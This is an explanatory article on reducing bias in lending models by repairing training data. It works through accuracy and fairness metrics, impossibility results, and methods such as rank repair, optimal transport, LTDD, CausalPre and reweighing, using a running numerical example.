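# Repairing data before training to reduce bias in lending decisions, and what it does to accuracy

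## What does a lender's model predict, and how are its accuracy and fairness measured?

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay. Lenders have long built scorecards from the records of earlier borrowers, and many now train machine-learning models on similar records. Those records can be biased against a group of people, and a model trained on them can pass the bias on to new applicants. One remedy is to change the data before training, which computer scientists call pre-processing. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) describes this as training a model on a "repaired" data set. A repair may change applicants' recorded features or outcomes, or the weight and number of the rows. It may also make the model worse at telling good payers from bad ones, which costs the lender money and can leave borrowers with debts they cannot pay.

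Better prediction does not by itself make lending fairer or less fair. According to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), Fuster and colleagues modelled a mortgage market and found that machine learning improved prediction and expanded credit overall, but could widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups. By contrast, the review in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reports that Bono and colleagues studied a large UK credit data set and found that machine learning raised accuracy without systematically worsening fairness across groups. This disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what each study measured.

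### From past loans to approvals

A lender starts with a table in which each row is a past loan. Most columns hold features, which are what the lender knew about the borrower at the time of application, such as income, existing debts and length of credit history. One column holds the label, the outcome the model learns to predict, usually whether the borrower repaid. Training the model means finding a rule that links the features to the label. In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) write the model's score as s(X) = P(y = 1 | X), the estimated probability that an applicant with features X repays (y = 1) rather than defaults (y = 0).

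The score only ranks applicants, so the lender picks a threshold and approves everyone above it. The right threshold depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. If a repaid loan earns 100 dollars and a default loses 400, a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 0.8, because 0.8 × 100 equals 0.2 × 400. Raising the threshold leads to fewer defaults but more refusals of people who would have repaid.

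To illustrate these measures, suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, the disadvantaged group. The lender knows who repaid, so it can compare those outcomes with the decisions a new model would have made.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 480 | 240 | 720 |
| Defaulted | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| Model approves, borrower repaid (true positive, TP) | 400 | 170 | 570 |
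| Model approves, borrower defaulted (false positive, FP) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Model refuses, borrower repaid (false negative, FN) | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Model refuses, borrower defaulted (true negative, TN) | 70 | 110 | 180 |

The base rate, here the share of a group that repays, is 480/600 = 80% in A and 240/400 = 60% in B. The table treats repayment as the positive outcome (the "positive class"), whereas many credit studies use default. *Credit Loan Decisions*, a worked example from the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, uses default, so a "false positive" there is a good payer whom the model would turn away. The table above counts the same person as a false negative. Readers who compare studies first need to check which outcome each one treats as positive.

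### How bias enters, and why deleting a column does not remove it

*Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) lists three common sources of bias. Historical bias comes from the world that the data describe. If employers paid members of B less for decades, B's incomes and savings will be lower even in accurate records. Measurement bias arises when a feature or label means different things for different groups. Representation bias arises when the data contain fewer examples of some groups than of others. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) adds omitted variables, which are facts that matter for the outcome but that nobody recorded. Lenders also lack repayment data for the applicants they rejected. These problems affect the label as well as the features, and a biased or missing label also makes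 measured accuracy less reliable.

Deleting the protected attribute, the characteristic such as race, sex or age on which decisions should not depend, leaves much of the same information in other columns. A permitted feature that carries this information is called a proxy. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples, and adds that the length of a credit history can stand in for age. Caton and Haas list income, occupation and working hours as possible proxies for gender. Location has a particularly bad history in the United States, where banks once mapped districts in which they would not lend, a practice known as redlining.

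Some proxies are obvious on their own and others work only in combination. Ten features that each differ slightly between men and women may together identify a person's sex quite reliably, and a flexible model can use that combination if it helps predict the label. So if a lender removes the most suspicious column, the model's decisions may hardly change.

A correlation is also not enough to measure the strength of a single proxy, because a feature may reveal little about most people and a great deal about a few. Sharma, who works at the online lender Upstart, therefore looks for the value or range of a feature where group membership is most concentrated, and compares that concentration with the group's overall share. In the running example, B makes up 40% of borrowers, or odds of 2 to 3. In a postcode where 80% of borrowers belong to B, the odds are 4 to 1, six times as high. For a group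 that makes up 3% of borrowers, a postcode where its share is about 16% is equally strong evidence. A flat rule such as "flag any postcode that is 95% one group" would almost never protect a small minority.

Real loans show what a "blind" model can do. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019 with a model that excluded race and gender. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the auditors trained a substitute on the same features. Their blind model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The loans' returns fitted this pattern: 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and 9.1% on loans to women against 8.3% for men. Relative to their actual risk, women were paying too much and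 Black borrowers too little. (The platform had to infer race and gender, largely from names, so the gaps are estimates.)

Two findings from this audit matter for data repair. First, leaving out the protected attribute produced errors that differed by group, but they did not always disadvantage the groups one would expect. Second, when Coots and colleagues added race and gender to the model, the group errors went away while the model's overall ability to rank borrowers barely changed, from 0.665 to 0.667 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Under the new model, approvals of Black applicants would have fallen by three percentage points, which shows that overall accuracy can barely change while the treatment of a group changes considerably.

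### Three places to reduce bias

Researchers usually sort the remedies by the point at which they act.

Repair before training, or pre-processing, changes the data but not the learning algorithm, so a lender can then train any kind of model. Waller and colleagues note that critics consider this intrusive because it alters the records. In-processing changes the learning algorithm, for example by adding a penalty that grows as the model's output becomes more closely tied to the protected attribute. It can balance accuracy and fairness directly during training, but it requires full access to the training process, and Kozodoi and colleagues note that a lender may need a regulator's approval to replace its scorecard. Post-processing changes the finished model's scores or decisions, leaving the data and model as they are. In the running example, a lender could lower B's threshold until the model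 approved 200 of B's 240 repayers, which would match A's rate of 400 in 480. However, the lender would need to know each new applicant's group when deciding, which raises legal problems.

The stage at which a method corrects bias also tends to determine how it defines fairness. Kozodoi and colleagues catalogued 22 methods, and all nine pre-processing methods aim at equal approval rates between groups. The in-processing and post-processing methods vary more, and several aim at equal error rates instead. This matters when a study reports that repair "works", because a method built to equalize approval rates will usually look best when fairness is measured by approval rates.

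### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the outcome: (TP + TN) / all = (570 + 180) / 1,000 = 0.75. This is only slightly better than approving all 1,000 borrowers without a model, which would be right 720 times, an accuracy of 0.72. Accuracy becomes less informative as defaults get rarer, because approving everyone is then right more often. In the Taiwanese credit card data that Fairlearn uses, predicting "no default" for everyone gives an accuracy of 78%. Default rates in the seven credit data sets of Kozodoi and colleagues range from 33% down to 4%, and at 4% the same rule would be 96% accurate.

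The two policies differ much more in profit than in accuracy. If the lender gains 100 dollars per repaid loan and loses 400 per default, the model in the example earns 570 × 100 − 100 × 400 = 17,000 dollars, while approving everyone loses 40,000. Because profit can differ this much when accuracy differs by only three points, several other measures count the two kinds of error separately.

- **Recall**, or the true positive rate, is the share of actual repayers whom the model approves: TP / (TP + FN) = 570/720 = 0.79.
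- **Precision** is the share of approved borrowers who repay: TP / (TP + FP) = 570/670 = 0.85.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.82.
- **Balanced accuracy** averages the correct rates in the two classes. The model approves 79% of repayers and refuses 180/280 = 64% of defaulters, so the result is 0.72.

Approving everyone correctly classifies every repayer but no defaulters, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than chance. But its F1 is 0.84, higher than the model's. F1 does not count true negatives, which here are the 180 defaulters the model correctly refuses. The result would be quite different if default were the positive class.

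Unlike these figures, AUC (short for "area under the curve") does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. The example has 720 × 280 = 201,600 such pairs. In 570 × 180 = 102,600 of them, the model approves the repayer and refuses the defaulter, so the repayer must have the higher score. In 150 × 100 = 15,000, it does the reverse, so the defaulter must have the higher score. The remaining 84,000 pairs fall on the same side of the threshold, and their order depends on the exact scores, which the table does not contain. Counting each of them as half right gives an AUC of 0.72. The AUC would be higher if the scores also usually ranked repayers above defaulters within the approved and refused groups. The 0.665 in the audit by Coots and colleagues came from thousands of real loans and the full set of the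 lender's features, which shows that repayment is hard to predict even with good data.

### Measuring fairness

The usual fairness measures compare one of these rates between groups. AIF360, an open-source library of bias measures and repairs, subtracts the advantaged group's rate from the disadvantaged group's, so a negative number means B does worse.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
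| Statistical parity difference | approval rate of B − approval rate of A | 0.55 − 0.75 = −0.20 |
| Disparate impact ratio | approval rate of B / approval rate of A | 0.55 / 0.75 = 0.73 |
| Equal opportunity difference | true positive rate of B − true positive rate of A | 0.708 − 0.833 = −0.125 |
| Average odds difference | average of the gaps (B − A) in true and false positive rate | (−0.125 − 0.104) / 2 = −0.115 |

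Waller and colleagues instead report absolute differences and put the advantaged group in the numerator of the ratio, so their disparate impact figure for the same decisions would be 1.36.

Statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio compare approval rates without considering who repays. The model approves 450 of 600 applicants in A and 220 of 400 in B, a ratio of 0.73. A common rule of thumb, the "80 percent rule", treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A perfect model that approved all 720 repayers and nobody else would also fail this rule. It would approve 80% of A and 60% of B, for the same statistical parity difference of −0.20 and a ratio of 0.75. The main objection to using approval ratios as evidence of discrimination is therefore that a low ratio may reflect differences in creditworthiness, a point Coots and colleagues make about audits of real lenders. The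 reply is that those differences may themselves come from past discrimination or biased records, in which case a "perfect" model would only reproduce them accurately.

Equal opportunity difference is the gap between the groups' approval rates among people who repaid. The model approves 83% of good payers in A and 71% in B. If it had approved B's good payers at A's rate, 30 more of them would have received loans. This is probably the easiest of the four gaps to call unfair, since it concerns people who did what the lender wanted.

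Average odds difference also covers defaulters, by averaging the gap in true positive rates with the gap in false positive rates. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of defaulters whom the model approves, which is 50/120 = 0.417 in A and 50/160 = 0.313 in B. B's members are therefore less likely to get a loan whether or not they would repay it. The two gaps can cancel. If the model approved B's good payers ten points less often than A's and B's defaulters ten points more often, the average would be zero, although the model would make more errors for both groups of B's applicants. AIF360 offers a version that averages the absolute gaps, which avoids this.

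Kozodoi and colleagues argue that fairness in lending should be measured by whether groups have equal error rates, a condition called separation or equalized odds. They reason that applicants who are wrongly refused lose an opportunity, but borrowers who cannot repay end up in debt and with worse access to credit later, so raising approvals in a group with more defaults can hurt the people it is supposed to help. They are less keen on equal precision, partly because ordinary training often comes close to it anyway and partly because a lender can achieve it while refusing far more good payers in one group than in the other. They also say that the choice of measure belongs in a wider public debate, which seems right, since it depends on whose losses count for more.

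### Why a model cannot satisfy every measure

It would be convenient to demand all of these at once. When base rates differ, that is impossible, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that for any yes-or-no classifier

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate,

where p is the group's base rate. The first factor is the number of repayers per defaulter, which is 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B, and no model can change it. Suppose a lender achieved a precision of 0.85 and a true positive rate of 0.80 in both groups. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 0.56 in A and 0.21 in B. Defaulters in A would be more than twice as likely to get a loan as defaulters in B, precisely because the other two rates are equal.

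Moving the threshold does not close the gap in error rates between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two equally sized groups, with base rates of 50% and 30% and scores that mean the same probability in both groups, and finds a gap at every threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about the scores themselves. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly: a score of, say, 0.7 means a 70% chance in each group, repayers have the same average score in both groups, and so do defaulters. The conditions can hold approximately only when the data come close to one of those two cases.

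Equal approval rates are even more demanding, because even perfect predictions would not produce them. To approve B at A's rate of 75%, the lender in the example would have to approve 300 of B's 400 borrowers, only 240 of whom repaid. However good the model was, at least 60 of those loans would go to people who defaulted, and B's precision would be at most 0.80, compared with 0.89 for A.

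## How are applicants' features repaired, and what is lost?

Feature repair changes values in applicants' records, such as income, so that they reveal less about which group each applicant belongs to, and it leaves the labels unchanged. If the repaired features look the same in both groups, any model that relies on them will approve both groups at the same rate. But some of the differences the repair removes may also help predict who repays.

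Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) introduced the best-known method in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, and AIF360 offers it as the "disparate impact remover". It compares each applicant with the rest of their own group. A Texas law that Feldman and colleagues mention works similarly. It admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas, so it ranks students within their school rather than across the state.

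### Replacing values by rank

For a numerical feature such as income, the method has four steps:

1. Find the applicant's rank within their own group, for example the 80th percentile.
2. Look up the income at that rank in every group.
3. Take the median of those incomes.
4. Put that median in place of the applicant's own income.

In symbols, let F<sub>g</sub>(x) be the rank of income x in group g, and let F<sub>g</sub><sup>−1</sup>(u) be the income at rank u in that group. The repaired income is

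x′ = F<sub>M</sub><sup>−1</sup>(F<sub>g</sub>(x)), where F<sub>M</sub><sup>−1</sup>(u) = median over all groups g of F<sub>g</sub><sup>−1</sup>(u).

Feldman and colleagues expected full repair to make predictions worse, so they also defined a partial repair. It moves each value only a fraction λ of the way:

x<sub>λ</sub> = (1 − λ)x + λx′.

Setting λ = 0 changes nothing, and setting λ = 1 repairs the data fully. The table shows both for five people in each group, with incomes in thousands of dollars. The median of two numbers is their midpoint.

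| Rank in group | Income, B | Income, A | Full repair, both groups | λ = 0.5, B | λ = 0.5, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 30 | 25 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Second | 30 | 45 | 37.5 | 33.75 | 41.25 |
| Middle | 40 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Fourth | 50 | 75 | 62.5 | 56.25 | 68.75 |
| Highest | 60 | 90 | 75 | 67.5 | 82.5 |

Repair preserves the order of applicants within each group. A higher income means a higher rank in the group, and a higher rank means a higher repaired income. A lender can therefore still find the best-paid applicants in each group.

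Repaired incomes can no longer be used to compare what applicants from different groups earn. A member of B who earns 60 now has a recorded income of 75, while a member of A who also earns 60 has a recorded income of 50. If repayment depends on how many dollars are left after rent, the repair has replaced a useful number with a misleading one. In effect, the lender assumes that an applicant's standing within their group is a better guide to repayment than the amount they earn.

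In the running example, 80% of A and 60% of B repaid, or 72% overall. If a lender fully repaired every feature and the model could no longer tell the groups apart, the average predicted chance of repayment would be about 72% in both groups. The model would underrate A by about eight points and overrate B by about twelve.

Feldman and colleagues proved that using the median as the target minimizes the total "earthmover distance", which is the average amount each group's values must move to match the target distribution, added up over the groups. With only two groups, any target between them would do equally well on this measure, and the midpoint splits the change evenly.

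Real groups differ in size, so ranks rarely line up as neatly as in the table. Feldman and colleagues counted the members of the smallest group and divided every other group into that many buckets, each represented by its median value. If the smallest group has 50 members and another has 5,000, each bucket holds about 100 people from the larger group, who all get the same repaired income. When one group is small, the model therefore loses some detail about people in the others.

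### Why it matters whether the features reveal the group

The reason for hiding group membership is a theorem that connects it to the 80 percent rule. Feldman and colleagues measure how well someone could guess an applicant's group from the features by the balanced error rate (BER), which is one minus the balanced accuracy of the guesses:

BER = ½ × [share of A wrongly guessed to be B + share of B wrongly guessed to be A].

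A BER of 0.5 is no better than chance. By the theorem, a data set allows decisions with an approval ratio of 0.8 or less exactly when someone can predict the group from the features with a BER of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the decisions approve.

The proof treats each lending decision as a guess about the applicant's group. In the running example, the model approves 75% of A and 55% of B. An observer who guesses "A" for everyone the model approves and "B" for everyone it refuses is wrong about 25% of A and 55% of B, which average to a BER of 0.40. Because this is below the theorem's limit of 0.5 − 0.55/8 = 0.43, the decisions must fail the 80 percent rule. Their approval ratio is 0.55/0.75 = 0.73.

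The general case works the same way. If the lender fails the rule, A's approval rate is at least β/0.8, or 1.25β, so the lender refuses at most 1 − 1.25β of A. The average of that share and β is at most 1/2 − β/8. Conversely, anyone who can predict applicants' group well can discriminate by approving everyone they predict is in A.

An auditor could use this test to check a lender's data without access to its model. The auditor trains a model to predict the group from applicants' features. If the best predictor has a BER above the limit, no model that uses those features can fail the 80 percent rule. But the auditor has to find the best predictor, since a weak one makes the data look safer than they are. The test also becomes less useful as approvals get rarer. If the lender approves 5% of group B, the limit is 0.494, and the features must be almost useless for guessing the group before the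 auditor can clear them.

Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, made the link more precise. They stated the theorem separately for each decision rule, which removes an ambiguity, since β depends on the rule as well as on the data. They also related it to the total variation distance d between the groups. This is the largest difference, over any range or combination of feature values, between the share of A and the share of B that falls there. The lowest possible BER is ½(1 − d), and if a lender approves a share a of the disadvantaged group, then

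disparate impact ratio ≥ 1 / (1 + d/a).

With d = 0.1, the ratio cannot fall below 0.85 if the approval rate is 55%, but it could be as low as 0.5 if the approval rate is 10%. A lender that approves fewer applicants therefore needs a more thorough repair to get the same guarantee.

### Repairing combinations of features

Feldman and colleagues proved that full repair hides the group completely when there is only one feature. When there are several, they repair each one separately, and the guarantee no longer holds because a combination of features can also act as a proxy for the group.

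Suppose each group has two borrowers. In group A, one earns 60 and owes 20, and the other earns 30 and owes 10. In group B, one earns 60 and owes 10, and the other earns 30 and owes 20. Both groups have the same incomes and the same debts, so repairing the columns one by one changes nothing. Yet income and debt together identify every borrower's group. A linear model would struggle to use this pattern, but a decision tree or a neural network could learn it easily.

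Del Barrio and colleagues instead repair whole rows at once. They treat each applicant as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. The cost is the squared Wasserstein distance,

W₂²(μ, ν) = the smallest possible average of ‖x − z‖²,

where the average runs over pairs that match points x from distribution μ with points z from distribution ν. The repair moves both groups to their Wasserstein barycenter, the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the two groups. With one feature and equal weights, this is the average of the two groups' incomes at each rank, so it gives the same 25, 37.5, 50, 62.5 and 75 as before.

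In the example with four borrowers, the closest match pairs people with equal incomes, because their debts differ by only 10, while people with equal debts have incomes that differ by 30. Moving each pair to its midpoint gives both groups the same two rows: an income of 60 with a debt of 15, and an income of 30 with a debt of 15. A borrower's group is therefore impossible to guess from the repaired data. The repair keeps all the information about income, but debt is now the same for everyone and no longer helps to predict anything.

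The result depends on how the lender scales the features. If both columns ran from 0 to 1, matching by debt would require as much total change as matching by income, and the repair could just as well erase income. A lender that knows income predicts repayment better than debt does would want to give income more weight. Matching also gets harder with more features, because any two applicants are then likely to differ in many ways.

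The earlier table shows a related weakness of partial repair. Before the repair, the incomes 30 and 60 occurred in both groups. At λ = 0.5 the groups have no income in common, so a sufficiently flexible model could identify everyone's group from income alone. This is partly because the example has only ten people, and in a large data set the two distributions would usually overlap more after partial repair. But moving values closer together does not guarantee that the group becomes harder to guess. Del Barrio and colleagues proposed a "random repair" that avoids this problem by fully repairing a randomly chosen share λ of the rows and leaving the rest alone. The total variation distance between the groups then shrinks to 1 − λ times its original value, but similar applicants are treated differently at random.

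### What the 2014 experiments found

Feldman and colleagues tested their method on two public data sets and on the exam results of 118 firefighters. Adult Income contains census records for 48,842 people and is used to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, with gender as the protected attribute. German Credit contains 1,000 loans marked good or bad, and they compared borrowers on either side of age 25. They made 21 versions of each data set: the original, ten strengths of the partial repair described above, and ten of a variant that moves people between values that already occur in the data. They then trained a support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with a boundary, and measured its balanced accuracy on held-out data.

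| | Balanced accuracy, no repair | Balanced accuracy, full repair |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | about 74% | about 72% |
| German Credit | about 72% | about 50% |

All the unrepaired data sets led to approval ratios below 0.8, and repair could raise all the ratios above that level. The two kinds of partial repair performed about equally well. Some partial repairs overshot, so the model favoured the group it had disadvantaged before.

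On the Adult Income data set, repair reduced accuracy only slightly, even when Feldman and colleagues repaired for gender and race together by ranking people within each of the four combined groups. The loss was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for gender alone and race alone, rather than their sum. They thought the size of the data set helped, since even the smallest combined group had many members.

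On German Credit, full repair left a model that was no better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspected that the cause was how the data set classifies borrowers, and noted that other repair methods also lost accuracy on it. But it is hard to see how removing information about age could reduce accuracy so much. Age predicts default only weakly in these data, and most of the borrowers are over 25. The repair preserves ranks within that group, so a model should still rank most borrowers about as well as before. Sampling noise does not fully explain the fall either. The test set held a third of the loans, about 333, so the balanced accuracy has a standard error of roughly three points, far less than the 22-point fall.

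Deleting categorical features may have contributed to the fall. The method needs values that it can put in order, so Feldman and colleagues first deleted every unordered categorical feature. In German Credit, these include the purpose of the loan and the type of housing. The unrepaired model also lacked these columns and still reached 72%, so deleting them did not directly cause the fall, but it left the repaired model with no unaltered features to rely on.

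Many of the remaining features take only a few values. The number of dependants, for instance, is either one or two. Hundreds of borrowers therefore share a rank, and when the software breaks these ties to divide them into buckets, it can give identical people different repaired values. A model that gives every applicant the same answer also scores 50%, so the classifier may have failed on the repaired data. The result is good evidence that rank repair can fail on a small data set with coarse features, but much weaker evidence of how much accuracy lenders usually lose by making decisions fairer. Later tests on larger credit data sets are a better guide to that loss.

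Feldman and colleagues also compared their method with three earlier ones, using results that Zemel and colleagues had published. At any level of fairness, they could choose a partial repair and a classifier that were more accurate than the earlier methods on both data sets. However, even before any repair, their logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than the published baseline, perhaps because they had weighted the two classes equally. Some of the apparent advantage therefore came from how they trained the model.

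### Subtracting the part that the group predicts

A simpler approach is to estimate how much of each feature the protected attribute explains and subtract only that. Li, Meng and colleagues (2022) called their version Linear-regression based Training Data Debugging (LTDD) in *Training data debugging for the fairness of machine learning software*. They borrowed the idea from software engineering, where a programmer looks for the faulty part of a program and leaves the rest alone.

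For each feature x, LTDD fits a straight line to the training data, x = a + b·s, where s is the protected attribute, coded as 0 or 1. A statistical test (the Wald test) then checks whether the slope b could plausibly be zero. If the p-value is below 0.05, the method replaces the feature with what is left after subtracting the prediction:

x′ = x − (a + b·s).

Otherwise the feature stays as it is. Applicants in the test data get the same subtraction.

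With ten borrowers instead of one at each income level in the first table, B's average income is 40 and A's is 60, so the line is 40 + 20s, with s = 0 for B and 1 for A. Subtracting it turns B's incomes into −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and A's into −30, −15, 0, 15 and 30. The averages are now equal but the spreads are not, and anyone with a value of 30 or −30 must belong to A. When the protected attribute is yes-or-no, LTDD just subtracts each group's average. This changes the data less than rank repair does, so it should usually preserve more useful information, but it also leaves more information about the group.

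The significance test makes the repair depend on the amount of data. With the original ten people, the same 20-point gap in average income has a p-value of about 0.16, so LTDD would not repair it. With a million loans split evenly between the groups and the same spread of incomes, a gap of 100 dollars would be significant. A lender with few applicants from a minority group could therefore miss large differences.

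Li and colleagues tested LTDD against four other methods on nine data sets, including German Credit and the Taiwanese credit card data, with three kinds of classifier. They reported that LTDD improved fairness more than the other methods and reduced performance by a similar amount or less. This is a favourable result for a light repair, but it averages over very different tasks, from heart disease to student grades, so it gives little indication of how much performance a lender would lose.

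LTDD handles one protected attribute at a time, and removing the effect of sex may widen differences by race. Pham, Do and colleagues (2024) extended it in *FAIREDU* by regressing each feature on several protected attributes at once and subtracting the combined prediction. On education data, they reported better fairness than earlier methods with minimal effect on accuracy. However, their equation adds up a separate effect for each attribute. If older women have lower recorded incomes than the separate effects of age and sex together predict, that extra gap stays in the data.

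### Keeping differences that predict repayment

Rank repair and LTDD aim to remove every difference between groups, so they face the same objection as approval ratios, that some differences reflect real creditworthiness. If members of B have less savings, for example, a model that ignores the difference will approve loans they cannot afford.

Causal repair is meant to answer this objection by separating acceptable from unacceptable routes of influence. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, ask the user to sort the features into three sets: "admissible" features, such as wealth, which may affect the decision even if they differ between groups; "inadmissible" ones, such as a postcode that mainly reflects race, which may not; and features that have no bearing on fairness. The goal, which computer scientists call justifiable fairness, is that group membership affects the outcome only through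 admissible features. Formally, changing a person's group while holding the admissible features fixed must leave the probability of each outcome the same, no matter which other features, if any, are also held fixed.

Earlier causal methods often needed a complete diagram of which features cause which others, and lenders rarely have one. Zheng and colleagues showed that it is enough to change how the label depends on the features. Their target distribution is

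P(all features) × P(label | admissible and neutral features).

CausalPre preserves the relationships among the features, including the differences between groups. To build the new data set, it measures how strongly each pair of features is related, sorts the features into small overlapping sets, and draws new rows one set at a time. It then draws each label using only the permitted features most closely related to the label. The output is a synthetic table of the same size, rather than an edited record for each borrower.

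To simplify, suppose income is the only admissible feature and each of the 1,000 borrowers in the running example has either a high or a low income.

| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, borrowers | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| High income, repaid | 390 (87%) | 80 (80%) | 470 (85%) |
| Low income, borrowers | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Low income, repaid | 90 (60%) | 160 (53%) | 250 (56%) |

The repaired data give everyone with a high income an 85% chance of a "repaid" label and everyone with a low income a 56% chance, regardless of group. The overall share labeled "repaid" changes from 80% to 78% in A and from 60% to 63% in B. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, and the remaining gap comes entirely from the difference in income between the groups. Full rank repair of income would have removed that difference from the model's inputs as well.

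Zheng and colleagues tested CausalPre on Adult Income, COMPAS (criminal defendants' records) and Census-KDD (about 196,000 people). They changed only the training data and tested the models on untouched records. They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a positive decision between groups among people with the same admissible features. On Census-KDD, CausalPre cut this measure by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for a random forest and 59% for a neural network, while AUC fell by less than 0.7%. The more flexible models probably picked up patterns that the repair had missed.

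These losses are much smaller than the German Credit loss, but the two results are not comparable. Feldman and colleagues aimed to remove all differences in approval rates, while CausalPre allows any difference that runs through an admissible feature. Also, none of the three data sets used to test CausalPre concerns lending.

With unlimited data, a model trained after simply deleting the protected and inadmissible columns would learn the same probabilities that CausalPre uses to draw its labels. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted a result as valid only if its AUC was at least as high as with deletion and its discrimination was no worse than in the original data. Only CausalPre met this standard consistently. Its practical advantage over deletion may be that a lender can pass the repaired table to another team, which can use all the columns without special precautions.

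The harder problem for a lender is deciding which features are admissible. A postcode may reveal race, but it may also show that the town's only large factory is about to close, which matters for repayment and does not yet appear in anyone's savings. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) uses this example to introduce LatentPre, a method that adds a hidden variable, such as local economic conditions. This variable influences both the postcode and the risk of default but is statistically independent of race. LatentPre estimates it by repeatedly guessing each borrower's hidden value from the current model, then updating the model to fit those guesses. The label may depend on the hidden variable but no longer on the postcode itself.

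To test this, they marked as inadmissible some useful features that they would normally have allowed, as a cautious lender might. LatentPre reduced average discrimination by 80% on Adult Income, 46% on COMPAS and 77% on Census-KDD, while AUC fell by 0.2%, 0.5% and 4.2% respectively. AUC fell most on Census-KDD, where they had reclassified six features instead of one, but it was still 2.2% higher on average than with the best competing method.

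This only partly answers the objection to full repair, because LatentPre can recover useful information from a suspect feature only if that information is unrelated to the protected attribute. If most of the factory's workers belong to group B, the risk of its closing is related to group membership, and the hidden variable cannot fully represent that risk. The lender would then have to either declare local economic conditions admissible and accept more refusals in group B, or leave them out and accept more defaults.

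## How do relabelling, reweighing and resampling change the training data?

A lender can also leave applicants' features unchanged and alter the recorded outcomes, the weight of each row or the number of rows. These repairs are meant to weaken the link between group and outcome. In the running example, 80% of group A and 60% of group B repaid, and a model trained on those records can learn to give applicants from B lower scores. If both groups repay at the same rate in the training data, the model is less likely to do so.

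Kamiran and Calders (2011) compared relabelling, reweighing and resampling in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They had tested an early version of relabelling in 2009 on German Credit, a data set that has since become a standard test. Waller and colleagues found that 15 of the 33 methods they surveyed had been evaluated on it. When Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on the unrepaired German loans, deleting the protected attribute narrowed the gap between the groups' good-credit ratings only from 11.1 points to 9.3.

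### Reweighing

Reweighing changes no value in the table. It attaches a weight to each row, and when the learning algorithm adds up its errors, a mistake on a row with weight 1.4 counts 1.4 times. The weight is the number of rows that a combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the number it actually has:

w(g, y) = (n<sub>g</sub> × n<sub>y</sub>) / (n × n<sub>g,y</sub>),

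where n is the number of borrowers, n<sub>g</sub> the number in group g, n<sub>y</sub> the number with outcome y, and n<sub>g,y</sub> the number with both.

| | Actual borrowers | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 480 | 600 × 0.72 = 432 | 0.9 |
| A, defaulted | 120 | 600 × 0.28 = 168 | 1.4 |
| B, repaid | 240 | 400 × 0.72 = 288 | 1.2 |
| B, defaulted | 160 | 400 × 0.28 = 112 | 0.7 |

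The weighted repayment rate is now 432/600 = 72% in A and 288/400 = 72% in B, the same as the overall rate.

Equal rates in the training data do not guarantee equal approval rates, because other features still differ between the groups. In the earlier example, three quarters of A's borrowers and one quarter of B's have a high income. If a model uses only income, reweighing changes its predicted chance of repayment from 85% to 82% for high incomes and from 56% to 60% for low ones. Most of B's borrowers still have low incomes, so the gap between the groups' average scores shrinks only from 15 points to 11.

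If the model also uses the group as an input, the gap almost disappears, but only because the weights lead the model to score B's members higher than A's members with the same income. For people with a high income, it predicts an 87% chance of repayment in B and 81% in A, although 80% of those in B and 87% of those in A actually repaid.

Weighting multiplies the odds of repayment that the model learns by the repayers' weight divided by the defaulters' weight. This ratio is 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 in A and 1.2/0.7 = 1.71 in B. A lender that keeps its threshold at 0.8 would then approve members of A only if they have at least an 86% chance of repaying, and members of B if they have at least a 70% chance. With the profit and loss figures used earlier, a loan with a 70% chance of repayment loses 50 dollars on average.

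Kamiran and Calders wanted models that use the protected attribute in training but not when making decisions. They tested their repairs on the Adult Income census data, with models that could use the attribute when making decisions and models that could not, and got very similar results. This may be because the data also records whether someone is a husband or a wife, which reveals their sex. A lender whose other columns reveal less about the group can expect reweighing to have a smaller effect when the model cannot use the attribute.

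### Relabelling the borrowers nearest the threshold

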